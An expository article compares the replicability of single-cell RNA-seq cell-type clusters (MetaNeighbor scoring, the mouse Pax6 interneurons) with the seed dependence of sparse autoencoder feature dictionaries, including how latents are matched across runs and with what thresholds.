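# Replicability of cell taxonomies and feature dictionaries across datasets and random seeds

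## Cell clusters, dictionary features, and the runs that produce them

Neuroscientists and machine-learning interpretability researchers both break systems that are too complicated to describe directly into lists of units. Neuroscientists divide a piece of brain into cell types, which they often look for by grouping cells that have similar genes switched on. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained neural networks, divide a model's internal activity into features, which are things the network seems to represent, such as "this is a legal citation" or "this is an adverb of frequency". In both fields an algorithm proposes the list, and there is no established correct list to compare it with. Researchers can still measure replicability, the degree to which the same units reappear when they repeat the analysis on new data or from a new random start.

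Crow, Paul and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing the replicability of cell types defined by single cell RNA-sequencing data*, found evidence that 24 of 45 subtypes of interneuron (inhibitory neurons of the cortex) replicated across laboratories. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two sparse autoencoders, the small networks that produce feature lists, on the same activations of the language model Llama 3 8B, and the two shared only about 30% of their features. One might have expected the feature lists to replicate better, since they came from one model, one body of text and one training recipe, whereas the cells came from different mice in different laboratories.

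The two figures measure different things, though. Crow and colleagues compared a few dozen groups of cells and counted a group as replicated when its pattern of gene activity identified a counterpart in another study. Paulo and Belrose compared lists of about 131,000 entries and counted an entry as replicated when its vectors pointed in nearly the same direction as those of its match in another list. Whether 53% of cell groups is a better result than 30% of dictionary entries depends on how each field produces the units it counts.

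### From tissue to a taxonomy

Nearly every cell in a mouse carries the same genes, but different kinds of cell have different genes switched on. A cell copies its active genes into RNA, and single-cell RNA sequencing counts the RNA copies of each gene in each of many cells.

*A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types* (2023) describes an atlas of the whole adult mouse brain by Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues. They cut the tissue into anatomically defined pieces, prepared 781 sequencing libraries, and measured gene expression in about 7 million cells. Quality control left about 4.3 million. The team later removed more groups, mostly debris or pairs of cells read as one, leaving about 4.0 million.

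Such an experiment yields a table of counts with a row for each cell and a column for each gene. The tutorial *Current best practices in single‐cell RNA‐seq analysis* describes the usual next steps. Analysts first rescale the counts, since the sequencer captures more RNA from some cells than from others, and replace each value x with log(x + 1), so that differences between cells reflect ratios of expression. A human dataset can have up to 25,000 gene columns, many of them nearly all zeros, so analysts typically keep only the 1,000 to 5,000 genes that vary most from cell to cell. They then reduce these to a smaller set of dimensions, commonly with principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of genes that account for most of the variation.

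A cluster is a group of cells that an algorithm puts together because their gene expression is similar. In the k-means algorithm, for example, the analyst picks a number of clusters, k. The algorithm places k centres at random positions, assigns every cell to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its cells, and repeats the last two steps. *Identification of cell types from single cell data using stable clustering* points out that the outcome therefore depends on the run as well as on k.

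The tutorial recommends a different algorithm, Louvain. It works on a graph that links each cell to its most similar neighbours (usually 5 to 100), and it looks for groups of cells with more links among themselves than expected from their total number of links. Louvain needs no k, but someone still has to choose a resolution parameter, which sets how coarse or fine the groups are.

A taxonomy arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, from broad classes down to fine types. Yao and colleagues grouped clusters by how strongly their gene expression correlated, relying on transcription factors (genes whose products switch other genes on and off). The final hierarchy has four levels: 34 classes, 338 subclasses, 1,201 supertypes and 5,322 clusters. The team also intervened directly, adding cells of midbrain and hindbrain types that were too scarce in their main dataset and adjusting the placement of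 a small fraction of clusters at the end.

Analysts name the clusters last. They look for marker genes, which are more active in one cluster than in the rest, and compare them with those reported in earlier work. Naming habits vary. Among the interneuron subtypes that Crow and colleagues compared, one laboratory's list includes "Smad3", named after a gene, and another's includes "Int14", a serial number. Newer atlases try to use established terms in their labels. In *Cross-species consensus atlas of the primate basal ganglia* (Johansen, Fu and colleagues, 2025), "STRd D1 Matrix MSN" means a medium spiny neuron of the dorsal striatum with the D1 dopamine receptor, from the compartment that anatomists call the matrix.

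A cluster is meant to correspond to a cell type, but giving it a name does not show that it does. Any clustering algorithm will divide any data into groups, according to the tutorial. Cells of one type can also land in separate clusters because they were in different states when captured. Marker genes do not show that a cluster is a cell type either, because the algorithm grouped the cells by gene expression, so the groups will differ in gene expression. The tutorial reports statistically significant markers even after clustering random simulated data. Evidence that a cluster is more than a product of its own dataset has to come from elsewhere, most obviously from a second dataset.

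### From activations to a dictionary

A language model reads text as a string of tokens, roughly words and pieces of words. At each layer, it turns each token into a vector of numbers, called the activation, which later layers use. The individual numbers are hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responded to Korean text, web requests, academic citations and English dialogue. A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations, so each neuron is involved in many features.

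A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to recover those directions. It is a small network with two halves. Write h for an activation with d entries. The encoder computes

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

and the decoder tries to rebuild the activation from the result:

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The vector z has one entry per latent, and there are usually many more latents than entries in h. Each latent has a row of the encoder matrix W_enc, which detects something in the activation, and a column of the decoder matrix W_dec, which writes it back. The b terms are constant offsets, and the rule σ sets most entries of z to zero. The decoder columns form the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations, each with 512 entries.

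The words "latent" and "feature" should be kept distinct, as Paulo and Belrose do. They use "latent" for an entry in the SAE and "feature" for the concept it may represent. The distinction is much like the one between a cluster and a cell type. Bricken and colleagues declined to say whether models are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

Training starts from random weights and adjusts them, batch by batch, to reduce a loss. The main part of the loss is the squared reconstruction error, ‖h − ĥ‖². This error alone is useless for finding features, because an SAE with at least as many latents as dimensions can rebuild the activations perfectly in endless ways, most of them meaningless. A sparsity constraint narrows the choice by requiring that only a few latents be active on any one token. Two ways of imposing it matter most here.

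A ReLU SAE uses σ(a) = max(0, a), which passes positive values and blocks negative ones, and adds a penalty on total activation to the loss:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|z_i|

A larger λ increases sparsity but worsens the reconstruction. The designers want to penalise the number of active latents, but that number provides no useful gradient because it does not change when a latent's value changes slightly, so they penalise the total activation instead. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe two side effects of this substitute. An SAE could lower the penalty without becoming sparser by shrinking every z_i and lengthening the decoder vectors to compensate, so the standard recipe fixes those vectors at length 1. The penalty also lowers the activation of latents that should be strongly active.

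A TopK SAE drops the penalty. It keeps the k largest values on each token and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher chooses the number of active latents directly; Barez and colleagues give 32 to 150 as the commonly reported range. The loss that Paulo and Belrose used for their TopK SAEs was the reconstruction error alone. (Other designs exist. A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each latent, and a gated SAE separates the decision whether a latent is on from the estimate of how strongly.)

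The two rules can rank the same dictionaries differently. Take the activation (1, 1) and suppose that one dictionary has the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), while another has a single diagonal direction of length 1. The first dictionary rebuilds the activation with two latents at 1 each, a total of 2. The second needs one latent at about 1.41, so a ReLU SAE's penalty is lower for the second dictionary. For a TopK SAE with k = 2, the dictionaries tie on this activation, since both rebuild it exactly with at most two latents. Real training uses billions of activations, and others may break the tie, but if they don't, the starting weights could determine which dictionary the SAE learns.

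Those starting weights come from a random seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices. Rerunning the same code on the same data with the same seed should reproduce the weights. Changing the seed makes training start from different weights.

### A label and a sum

At any given level of a taxonomy, a cell normally gets one label. In the mouse atlas, for example, it belongs to one of 34 classes and one of 338 subclasses. Yao and colleagues also sorted the classes into seven "neighbourhoods" for convenience, but kept these out of the hierarchy, partly because they overlap. The one-label rule is a convention that applies even to a cell halfway between two types, and it does not always match the biology. *A Community Standard Multispecies Cell Atlas of the Basal Ganglia* (2026), from the BRAIN Initiative Cell Atlas Network, describes discrete types as coexisting with graded variation.

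An activation, by contrast, is a sum. Writing d_i for the decoder vector of latent i, the decoder's formula becomes

ĥ = b_dec + z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + …

with most of the z_i equal to zero and perhaps several dozen not. One token can be an adverb, sit inside a contract and begin a sentence, all at once, and the SAE adds up a vector for each.

When two taxonomies of the same cells disagree, they put some cells in different clusters, and a researcher can identify those cells. Two dictionaries, however, can reconstruct the same activations equally well with different vectors, as in the toy case, and neither need be wrong on any particular token. Researchers can compare two clusters by checking whether the cells in one resemble the cells in the other. They can compare two latents by direction or by when and how strongly they fire, and the latents could match on one but not the other.

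### Why a unit should recur

Other laboratories can use a cell type only if they can find it. In much of modern neuroscience, experimenters pick a gene that is active in the cells they want and use it to make those cells glow, fire or fall silent. Crow and colleagues valued replicated subtypes partly because their marker genes hold up across studies and so make safer targets. The basal ganglia atlas gives similar reasons for agreeing on a reference list of types, including that researchers should mean the same thing by the same name and be able to map new data onto the list. If a type appears in only one dataset, a tool aimed at its markers may hit a mixture of cells, and other laboratories can't check claims about it, such as that it is especially vulnerable to a disease.

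How much seed dependence matters for interpretability depends on what the dictionary is for. The most ambitious use is as an inventory of everything the model represents. Paulo and Belrose quote an earlier hope to "identify and enumerate over all features in a model", which might let researchers verify a safety property such as that the model will never lie. That plan needs a complete list. If the list changes with the seed, failing to find a feature in one dictionary is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it, because the next dictionary might contain it. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, go further and tie the usefulness of SAEs in general to whether features reappear across training runs. That seems too strong for some purposes. Someone who wants a detector for a single concept can test one latent on fresh text and keep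 it if it works, even if other seeds would not have produced it. But to reproduce a published finding about a latent, other researchers need to be able to find that latent again, which is why *Aligned Training* (2026) treats seed dependence as a threat to reproducibility.

### What can differ between two runs

"Run it again" can mean many things, because each step above involves a choice.

For cells, the choices begin before any computing. Experimenters choose the species, the individual animals or human donors, how to cut the tissue, whether to sequence whole cells or only nuclei, and which chemistry to use. They also partly control the mixture of cells. Johansen and colleagues, for example, sorted their nuclei so that about 70% would come from neurons. The analyst then sets quality cut-offs, normalises the data and selects genes. *Statistically principled feature selection for single cell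 transcriptomics* notes that the field has no accepted definition of the "most informative" genes, and that methods differ both in how they measure variation and in how many genes they keep. Next, the analyst chooses the number of compressed dimensions, the number of neighbours, the clustering algorithm, its resolution and its random start, and finally judges which clusters to merge, discard or rename. No resolution is neutral because, according to *CAdir*, there is no clear definition of a cell type and researchers often want different levels of detail.

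The list is shorter for dictionaries, and almost all of it is in software. Researchers choose the model, the layer and the place within the layer where they collect activations, then the training text and how much of it to use. They set the number of latents, the sparsity rule and its strength (λ or k), and the details of the optimiser. They also need a policy for dead latents, which almost never fire. According to Barez and colleagues, these can make up 10 to 50% of a poorly tuned dictionary. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset theirs to match activations that the SAE was reconstructing poorly. The order of the training data and the seed for the SAE's initial weights can also vary. Paulo and Belrose changed only that seed and kept the data and their order the same.

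## Scoring a cell type by predicting it in another dataset

With so many choices to make, two laboratories rarely find the same number of clusters, let alone give them the same names. In 2015 Zeisel and colleagues sorted interneurons from the mouse cortex and hippocampus into 16 subtypes. A year later Tasic and colleagues sorted interneurons from the mouse cortex into 23, and tried to match the two lists using a few marker genes. A few subtypes matched one to one, but others had several possible matches or none.

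One remedy is to pool the cells of both studies and cluster them again, but this usually requires correcting for technical differences between the laboratories, and the correction methods assume that the datasets share cell types. Crow and colleagues wanted to measure how far that is true, so they kept the datasets separate and used each laboratory's labels. Their method, MetaNeighbor, tests replication by prediction. If a cell type has a distinctive pattern of gene expression, a simple algorithm should be able to use one laboratory's labelled cells to identify the same type among another laboratory's cells.

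### From correlations to votes

Like most clustering pipelines, MetaNeighbor works from a list of highly variable genes. Crow and colleagues sorted each dataset's genes into ten bins by average expression, dropped the bin with the highest expression, and took the most variable quarter of each remaining bin. They then kept only the genes selected in every dataset. This requirement excludes more genes as datasets are added, so for larger collections they suggest keeping genes selected in a majority of datasets. The user guide, Bioconductor's *MetaNeighbor*, warns that the usual cut-off for a good score may not apply with fewer than 200 genes.

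MetaNeighbor computes a Spearman correlation between every pair of cells, within and across datasets, by ranking the chosen genes in each cell from least to most active and correlating the ranks. Because only the order matters, the correlation is unaffected if one laboratory rescaled its counts and another took logarithms. MetaNeighbor then ranks all the correlations and rescales the ranks to lie between 0 and 1, which stops a few extreme values from dominating. These rescaled ranks form a network, with a similarity weight w_ij between any two cells i and j.

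Next, the method hides the cluster labels of one dataset, the test set. The cells in the other datasets keep their labels and serve as training data. For each test cell i and each training cluster c, MetaNeighbor computes a vote:

v_i(c) = (Σ_{j in c} w_ij) / (Σ_j w_ij)

The numerator sums the cell's similarity weights to the members of c, and the denominator sums its weights to all cells in the network. If a cell's weights sum to 50, and 20 of that comes from members of c, its vote for c is 0.4. Without the division, a cell that correlates fairly well with everything would get a high vote for every cluster. In later code from Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory (CSHL), where the method originated, the denominator covers only the training study that c belongs to. The word "vote" is slightly misleading, because every labelled cell contributes in proportion to its similarity rather than picking a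 single winner.

To score the votes, MetaNeighbor goes back to the hidden labels. It ranks the test cells by their vote for c and checks whether the members of a particular test cluster come out on top. The score is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen member of the test cluster ranks above a randomly chosen non-member. A perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Suppose the test cluster has N cells, the comparison group has M cells, and R is the sum of the members' ranks, counting up from 1 for the lowest vote. Then

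AUROC = (R − N(N + 1)/2) / (N × M)

Each dataset takes a turn as the test set, and the method averages the scores.

The votes use only labels from outside the test dataset, but each test cell is ranked only against other cells in its own dataset. This removes much of the effect of technical noise. If one laboratory's chemistry makes all its cells equally less similar to the training data, their ranking stays the same. The size of the training cluster also matters little, because a bigger cluster raises every test cell's vote.

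### An example with five cells

Suppose a training cluster A comes from one laboratory and a test dataset of five cells comes from another. The second laboratory has labelled two of its cells A, and their votes for the training cluster are 0.8 and 0.6. Its only cell of type B, the closest competing type, has a vote of 0.7. The two cells of type C have votes of 0.4 and 0.3.

There are six ways to pair an A cell with a cell of another type, and the A cell has the higher vote in five of them. The exception pairs the A cell at 0.6 with the B cell at 0.7. So A scores 5/6, or about 0.83, against all others. The formula gives the same answer. The A cells have ranks 5 and 3, so R = 8, and (8 − 3)/6 = 5/6. If the comparison group contains only B, there are two pairs, and the A cell has the higher vote in one, so the score is 1/2, the same as expected from guessing.

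The cells of type C account for the difference. If the second laboratory had collected ten more of them, all with votes below 0.6, A would win 25 of 26 pairs and score 0.96, though its cells would be just as hard to tell from B's.

### Random genes on an easy task

Crow and colleagues first tested the undisputed distinction between neurons and other brain cells, using eight datasets with 13,928 cells in total. They tried 106 groups of genes that share a function, taken from the Gene Ontology catalogue, and random gene sets of similar sizes, rather than one list of variable genes. Every set scored above chance, and the random sets averaged 0.80.

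Randomly chosen genes can identify a neuron in another laboratory's data because neurons and non-neuronal cells differ in the activity of a great many genes. A random set of a few hundred will include plenty that differ, and their contributions add up in the correlation between cells. Consistent with this, random sets of 800 genes scored about 0.1 higher on average than random sets of 100, and their scores varied less.

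An AUROC of 0.80 on this task is therefore weak evidence for anything finer than "this is a neuron", because the comparison group is so different from the target that almost any measurement separates them. Scores fell when the comparison group was more similar. Crow and colleagues used the method to distinguish 2,809 excitatory neurons (which make other neurons more likely to fire) from 1,162 inhibitory ones across four studies, and the gene sets averaged 0.69. When they compared individual subtypes of interneuron with all other interneurons, random sets averaged 0.67. Readers should compare a MetaNeighbor score with the score random genes get on the same task, since 0.5 is too low a baseline.

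The list of variable genes easily exceeds this higher bar, scoring 0.99 on excitatory and inhibitory neurons. Scores on this task generally rose with the variability of the genes in a set, but the most variable 1% of genes scored only 0.47. Gene function also mattered somewhat. Cell-adhesion genes helped separate excitatory from inhibitory neurons, but not neurons from other cells.

### Rare types and subtle types

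New subtypes are harder to find than neurons because they may contain few cells and differ from their neighbours in few genes. Crow and colleagues simulated both difficulties with three datasets that each had more than 100 excitatory and 100 inhibitory neurons. To make the excitatory neurons rare, they sampled the cells so that 1% to 20% were excitatory. To make the difference between the two types subtle, they replaced part of each excitatory cell's expression profile with values from an inhibitory cell. At 90% subtlety, an excitatory cell kept a tenth of its own values. They ran each combination of rarity and subtlety 100 times.

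Rarity made almost no difference to the average score, even with a single excitatory cell in the test data, but subtlety lowered it. With the best-performing functional group of genes, the average was 0.71 at almost 90% subtlety and fell to chance when subtlety exceeded 99%. The variable genes did at least as well.

The result for rare types is less reassuring than it sounds because individual scores become less certain as a group shrinks. The mean AUROC need not drop, since an AUROC averages over pairs of cells, but a researcher with a real dataset gets one score, not the mean of 100. With one excitatory cell, that score is just the cell's position in the ranking. The subtlety scale measures the fraction of the large difference between excitatory and inhibitory neurons that remains. Crow and colleagues reasonably call 90% extreme, but the simulation does not establish how far two neighbouring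 interneuron subtypes differ on this scale.

### Three lists of interneurons

For the main test, Crow and colleagues compared 45 labels covering 1,583 interneurons. Tasic's list supplied 23 of the labels and Zeisel's supplied 16. The other six came from a related study by Paul and colleagues, in the same laboratory group. Paul's team based its labels on how it had selected the cells, which was by marker genes, developmental lineage, position in the cortex and time of birth, rather than on clustering their gene expression.

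Crow and colleagues used each label in turn as the training cluster, with the other interneurons of the test study as the comparison group. They counted two labels as matching if each was the other's best match across studies, or if the pair scored at least 0.95. The 24 labels that found a match formed 11 replicated subtypes, which scored between 0.91 and 1.00 when the variable genes were used. The highest-scoring subtype was a type of interneuron with long-range connections, labeled "Sst Chodl" in Tasic, "Int1" in Zeisel and "Som-Nos1" in Paul. Only one other subtype appeared in all three studies.

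The overall rate was 53%, but it varied between the lists. All six of Paul's labels had a match, compared with 11 of Tasic's 23 and 7 of Zeisel's 16. For the labels that came from clustering alone, the rate was 18 of 39, or 46%, which is the better measure of how often a freshly clustered subtype replicated. Paul's higher rate doesn't show that its way of defining types is better, since six broad, well-studied types should be easier to find than 39 new ones.

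The other 21 labels were not necessarily mistakes either. One laboratory had 23 labels and the other had 16, so matching them one to one would leave at least seven over even if both had divided the same cells sensibly. For example, among interneurons that express the gene *Pvalb*, nearly all of Tasic's subtypes, as well as Zeisel's "Int3", scored above 0.9 for Paul's single "Pv" type. Crow and colleagues suggest that these may all belong to one broader type, which Tasic's team had divided more finely.

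To find marker genes for the matched subtypes, Crow and colleagues combined the statistical evidence for each gene across studies. One candidate for the long-range interneurons was *Ptn*, a growth factor gene, and they confirmed its activity in these cells by labelling them in mouse tissue. The overall expression pattern of another subtype, "Ndnf Car4", replicated with a score of 0.95, but no gene met their requirements for a marker in every study.

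### Testing a cluster against its nearest rival

The five-cell example points to the original score's most serious weakness, which is that a researcher can raise the score by including cells that nobody would confuse with the target. Crow and colleagues acknowledged this in 2018, warning that an unreasonable comparison group gives misleading results. They said the closest group is usually the most appropriate and recommended working down from broad categories to fine ones.

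*Scaling up reproducible research for single-cell transcriptomics using MetaNeighbor* (Fischer, Crow and colleagues, 2021) sets out a standard procedure that still keeps the datasets separate and can handle millions of cells in minutes. The Gillis lab's notebook, *Protocol 1*, applies it to four human pancreas datasets. About 65% of the cells are endocrine, meaning that they release hormones such as insulin. Any non-endocrine cell resembles other non-endocrine cells more than it resembles endocrine cells, so even two unrelated non-endocrine types will score above 0.65. The notebook then repeats the analysis with only the endocrine cells. Each endocrine type still scores close to 1 with its namesakes in other studies, as a real match should when the comparison gets harder, while scores between different types, such as alpha and beta cells, fall sharply.

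The one-versus-best score narrows the comparison automatically. For each training cluster, MetaNeighbor finds the two closest clusters in the test dataset and calculates the AUROC for cells in the closest against cells in the second closest. In the five-cell example, this gives the 1/2 for A against B, and cells of type C don't affect it, however many there are. As rules of thumb from experience, the Gillis lab suggests 0.7 as a strong result on this score and 0.9 on the older one.

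The procedure then looks for reciprocal best matches, which are pairs of clusters from different studies in which each cluster is the best match in its own study for the other. Checking both directions helps when a type is missing from one dataset. For example, two of the pancreas studies had no cluster of mast cells, a kind of immune cell. Mast cells from the other studies best matched a type of connective-tissue cell in those two, but those connective-tissue cells matched other clusters better, so the match was not reciprocal.

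Reciprocity isn't strong evidence by itself, though. Because the original score averages the two directions, the highest-scoring pair between any two datasets is always reciprocal, even if the datasets have no cell types in common. The Bioconductor guide therefore warns that comparing brain with pancreas will probably produce some spurious matches. Guarding against these also requires a minimum score and datasets that can be expected to share cell types.

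Reciprocal matches form groups called meta-clusters, which the software manual, *Single cell replicability analysis* (Crow, Ballouz and colleagues, 2026), defines as connected components. If cluster 1 is a reciprocal match for clusters 2 and 3, all three belong to the same meta-cluster, whether or not 2 and 3 match each other. For each link, the score must exceed the threshold in both directions. In the pancreas data, the procedure found 12 meta-clusters, seven of which included all four studies. One of the smaller ones joined a group originally labeled "unclassified" to another study's Schwann cells, which support nerves.

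A second notebook, the Gillis lab's *Protocol 2*, contains an example of a false match. It compares Tasic's clusters with a large reference taxonomy of the mouse motor cortex. Tasic's "Sst Chodl" matched the reference type of the same name at more than 0.999, but it also matched "L6b Ror1", an excitatory type, at more than 0.98. The test data included only inhibitory neurons, so L6b Ror1 had no counterpart there. Some cells still had to rank highest for it, and these were the Sst Chodl cells, which are long-range interneurons.

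This pair would have counted as a match under the 2018 criterion of 0.95. The reference supplied only the training clusters, so the usual reciprocity check wasn't possible. Limiting the reference to inhibitory types removed L6b Ror1, and the next-best match was then a related subtype at 0.89. The one-versus-best score lowered that subtype to 0.43 and left the true match at 1.

The harder comparison gives much lower scores when clusters are very fine. French, Suresh and Gillis (2025), in *Cluster replicability in single-cell and single-nucleus atlases of the mouse brain*, compared the mouse atlas by Yao and colleagues with a second whole-brain atlas that also has more than 5,000 clusters. Almost every cluster had a counterpart with a score above 0.95 against all other cells. Against the next-best candidate, the average score was 0.60 in one direction and 0.63 in the other. Situations much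 like the contrived five-cell example seem to be normal in a large atlas.

### Different depths and circular labels

Laboratories cluster cells to different depths, and a tougher comparison group does not solve this problem and can make it worse. Suppose one laboratory has a cluster A and another has split the same cells into A1 and A2 for no good reason. The cells of A1 and A2 will get similar votes for A, so the one-versus-best score will be close to 1/2, even though all of them may belong to A. A low score can therefore mean either that the match is poor or that the test dataset contains two clusters of the same cell type.

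Crow and colleagues used the published labels because they wanted to assess the field's clustering practice along with its data, and they accepted this limitation. To address it, they looked at several levels of the hierarchy and took moderately high scores seriously. In the *Pvalb* case, they treated several scores above 0.9 as evidence for one broad type. Similarly, in the Protocol 2 notebook, one of Tasic's subtypes, "Sst Tacstd2", matched two reference clusters at more than 0.95 even on the one-versus-best score. A list of reciprocal pairs alone would not show this kind of relationship.

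A more serious concern is that the test may be circular, because most of the labels come from clustering gene expression, and MetaNeighbor then uses gene expression to test them. Within a single dataset, this would be as uninformative as finding marker genes for the clusters. Testing on another dataset removes the crudest form of the problem, since there is no reason to expect a cluster that one laboratory derived from random noise to predict anything about another laboratory's cells.

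But different laboratories can make the same errors, and these can also produce matching groups of cells. In the pancreas data, two of the studies had a leftover group of cells with no type label. These two groups were reciprocal best matches with a score of 0.91, enough to pass the 0.9 rule. The stricter one-versus-best procedure set them aside as outliers. According to the Gillis lab, such outliers usually contain damaged cells, contamination or pairs of cells read as one. An artefact that was distinct and common enough could presumably pass the stricter test too.

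Crow and colleagues conceded that their estimates "must be regarded as optimistic" for this reason and called for other kinds of data to support them. Paul's six types provide some of this support, since they did not come from clustering and all of them were matched. However, the matching still relied on gene expression, so a high score supports the claim that a pattern of expression recurs but does not establish that the pattern is a cell type.

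### The missing Pax6 interneurons of the mouse

Large atlas projects soon adopted the method. *A transcriptomic and epigenomic cell atlas of the mouse primary motor cortex* used a modified version to compare clusters across seven datasets, and *Comparative cellular analysis of motor cortex in human, marmoset and mouse* used one-versus-best scores to compare clusters across species.

Atlases of the primate cortex list nine subclasses of interneuron, including Pax6, which is named after a gene. Mouse atlases have no such subclass, although researchers have sampled the mouse more thoroughly than any other species. Either the subclass evolved in primates, or mouse researchers had classified the same cells under other names. There were hints of misclassification, because in mouse data the *Pax6* gene is active in scattered parts of the Lamp5, Vip and Sncg subclasses.

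Werner, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *The misplaced mouse Pax6 interneuron subclass*, used MetaNeighbor to compare mouse clusters with primate subclasses. Their primate reference combined data from humans, chimpanzees, gorillas, macaques and marmosets. They first compared eight mouse datasets with one another and kept only the clusters that recurred. They limited the data to 11,228 genes with exactly one counterpart in each species. For each mouse cluster, they then found the two most similar primate subclasses and measured how well the cluster distinguished one from the other.

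All nine primate subclasses, including Pax6, had a mouse counterpart. Nearly all of the mouse clusters labelled Sncg matched the primate Pax6 subclass best, as did some of those labelled Lamp5 and Vip. These Lamp5 and Vip clusters were also more similar to each other than to the other clusters that shared their labels. The mouse clusters closest to the primate Sncg subclass were mostly labelled Vip, and the match was weak.

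So the mouse appears to have Pax6 interneurons, mostly labeled Sncg. The primate Sncg subclass is now the candidate for a cell type new to primates. Werner and colleagues checked whether it matched weakly only because it was poorly defined, but it reappeared clearly in two further primate datasets. In the tree shrew, which is more closely related to primates than the mouse is, they found cells with the primate Pax6 pattern but none with a clear primate Sncg pattern.

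The confusion arose from naming subclasses after single genes. *SNCG* is a strong marker of the mouse Sncg subclass, but it marks the primate Sncg subclass poorly because in primates the gene is more active in interneurons from a different part of the embryonic brain. Two laboratories that followed the usual rule of looking for the named gene could therefore give the same label to different cells. MetaNeighbor avoids this by using about 1,000 variable genes, so a change in one gene's activity between species has little effect.

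The reassignment is based on gene expression, and recordings of electrical activity separated the subclasses much less clearly. It also depends on lenient cut-offs. Werner and colleagues accepted mouse clusters with an average one-versus-best score of 0.60 or more, below the 0.7 considered strong in the 2021 notebook. They discarded clusters that scored below 0.60 or fell between two primate subclasses, along with primate clusters not found in all five species. The correspondence between nine subclasses in each group therefore applies only to the remaining clusters, and they note that some of the discarded ones could be real evolutionary intermediates.

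## Pairing the features of two sparse autoencoders

An SAE's latents are numbered arbitrarily, whereas the mouse and primate cell clusters had names, even if some were wrong. Shuffling the encoder's rows and the decoder's columns in the same way would renumber the latents without changing the features or the function the SAE computes. Two runs that learned identical features would almost certainly store them in different orders, so comparing latent 500 in one run with latent 500 in the other is pointless.

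Two SAEs that start from the same weights can be an exception. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection began from the same seed. They suspect this helps explain why another group could match latents between neighbouring layers in that collection.

A researcher generally has to match the latents of one SAE with those of the other, then decide whether the two latents in each pair are close enough to count as the same feature.

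### Nearest neighbours and one-to-one partners

Most comparisons use the decoder vectors and measure how nearly two of them point the same way. Their cosine similarity is 1 if they have the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The simplest rule takes each latent a_i in dictionary A and finds its nearest neighbour in dictionary B:

s_i = max over j of cos(a_i, b_j)

This is cheap to compute and gives every latent its own score. However, several latents in A can pick the same latent in B.

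One-to-one matching forbids this. Each latent gets a different partner, and the chosen pairing π is the one that makes the total similarity as large as possible:

total = Σ_i cos(a_i, b_π(i))

The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing without trying every possible one, but its running time grows with the cube of the number of latents. Paulo and Belrose did this work at EleutherAI, a research group that needed 8 hours and over 300 gigabytes of memory to match dictionaries of 131,000 latents.

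A latent's encoder and decoder vectors start out the same but can diverge in training, so two latents might have similar decoder vectors but respond to different inputs. Paulo and Belrose therefore matched the encoder vectors separately, as well as the decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared only if both matchings paired the same two latents and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

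### Three latents, three answers

Suppose each dictionary has three latents, with these cosines between their decoder vectors:

| | b1 | b2 | b3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| a2 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| a3 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.20 |

The nearest neighbour of a1 is b1, and the nearest neighbour of both a2 and a3 is b2. The cosine similarities of these pairs are 0.95, 0.80 and 0.75, so with a threshold of 0.7 all three features of A count as shared, and the mean similarity is 0.83.

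Under one-to-one matching, only one latent can be matched to b2. Matching it to a2 leaves a3 with b3, for a total of 0.95 + 0.80 + 0.20 = 1.95. Matching it to a3 leaves a2 with b3, for a total of 0.95 + 0.30 + 0.75 = 2.00, so the algorithm picks this option. Now two features are shared and the mean is 0.67. a2 no longer counts as shared, even though it is closer to b2 than a3 is, because the algorithm maximises the total, and moving a2 from b2 to b3 loses 0.50 while moving a3 would lose 0.55.

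The nearest-neighbour score also depends on which dictionary comes first. The best cosines starting from B are 0.95, 0.80 and 0.30, so only two features are shared and the mean is 0.68. If the encoder matching had paired b2 with a2 instead of with a3, the strict rule would accept only a1. The same two dictionaries can therefore have three, two or one of their three features in common, depending on how they are compared.

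On real SAEs, the choice between nearest neighbours and one-to-one matching matters very little. Paulo and Belrose found essentially the same fraction of shared features with either method, because one-to-one matching paired the great majority of latents with their nearest neighbours. The exceptions were latents like a2, whose nearest neighbour already had a partner. Gerasimov and colleagues found that 97.8% of the features matched under at least one rule were matched under both. Crowding like that in the example is evidently rare at a cosine of 0.7.

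A cosine threshold of 0.7 for matching two features corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees and has no special geometric meaning. EleutherAI chose it because it excluded over 99% of the latents on which the encoder and decoder matchings disagreed. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) set its threshold by experiment, adding latents from one SAE to a smaller one and checking whether the reconstruction improved, which would mean that the latent had added new information. For SAEs trained on the language model GPT-2, latents whose highest cosine similarity with any latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7 tended to improve the reconstruction, while those above 0.7 tended to worsen it. For SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B, the threshold was closer to 0.4.

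Later work has kept the 0.7 threshold but applied it in different ways. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) matches features by nearest neighbour. It labels a feature stable if it has a match in every other run and unstable if it has a match in none, and leaves the rest unlabelled. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports three scores for the same SAEs: the mean best cosine, the fraction of latents whose best cosine exceeds 0.7, and the fraction that pass the strict rule. Comparing percentages across papers requires knowing which measure each one uses.

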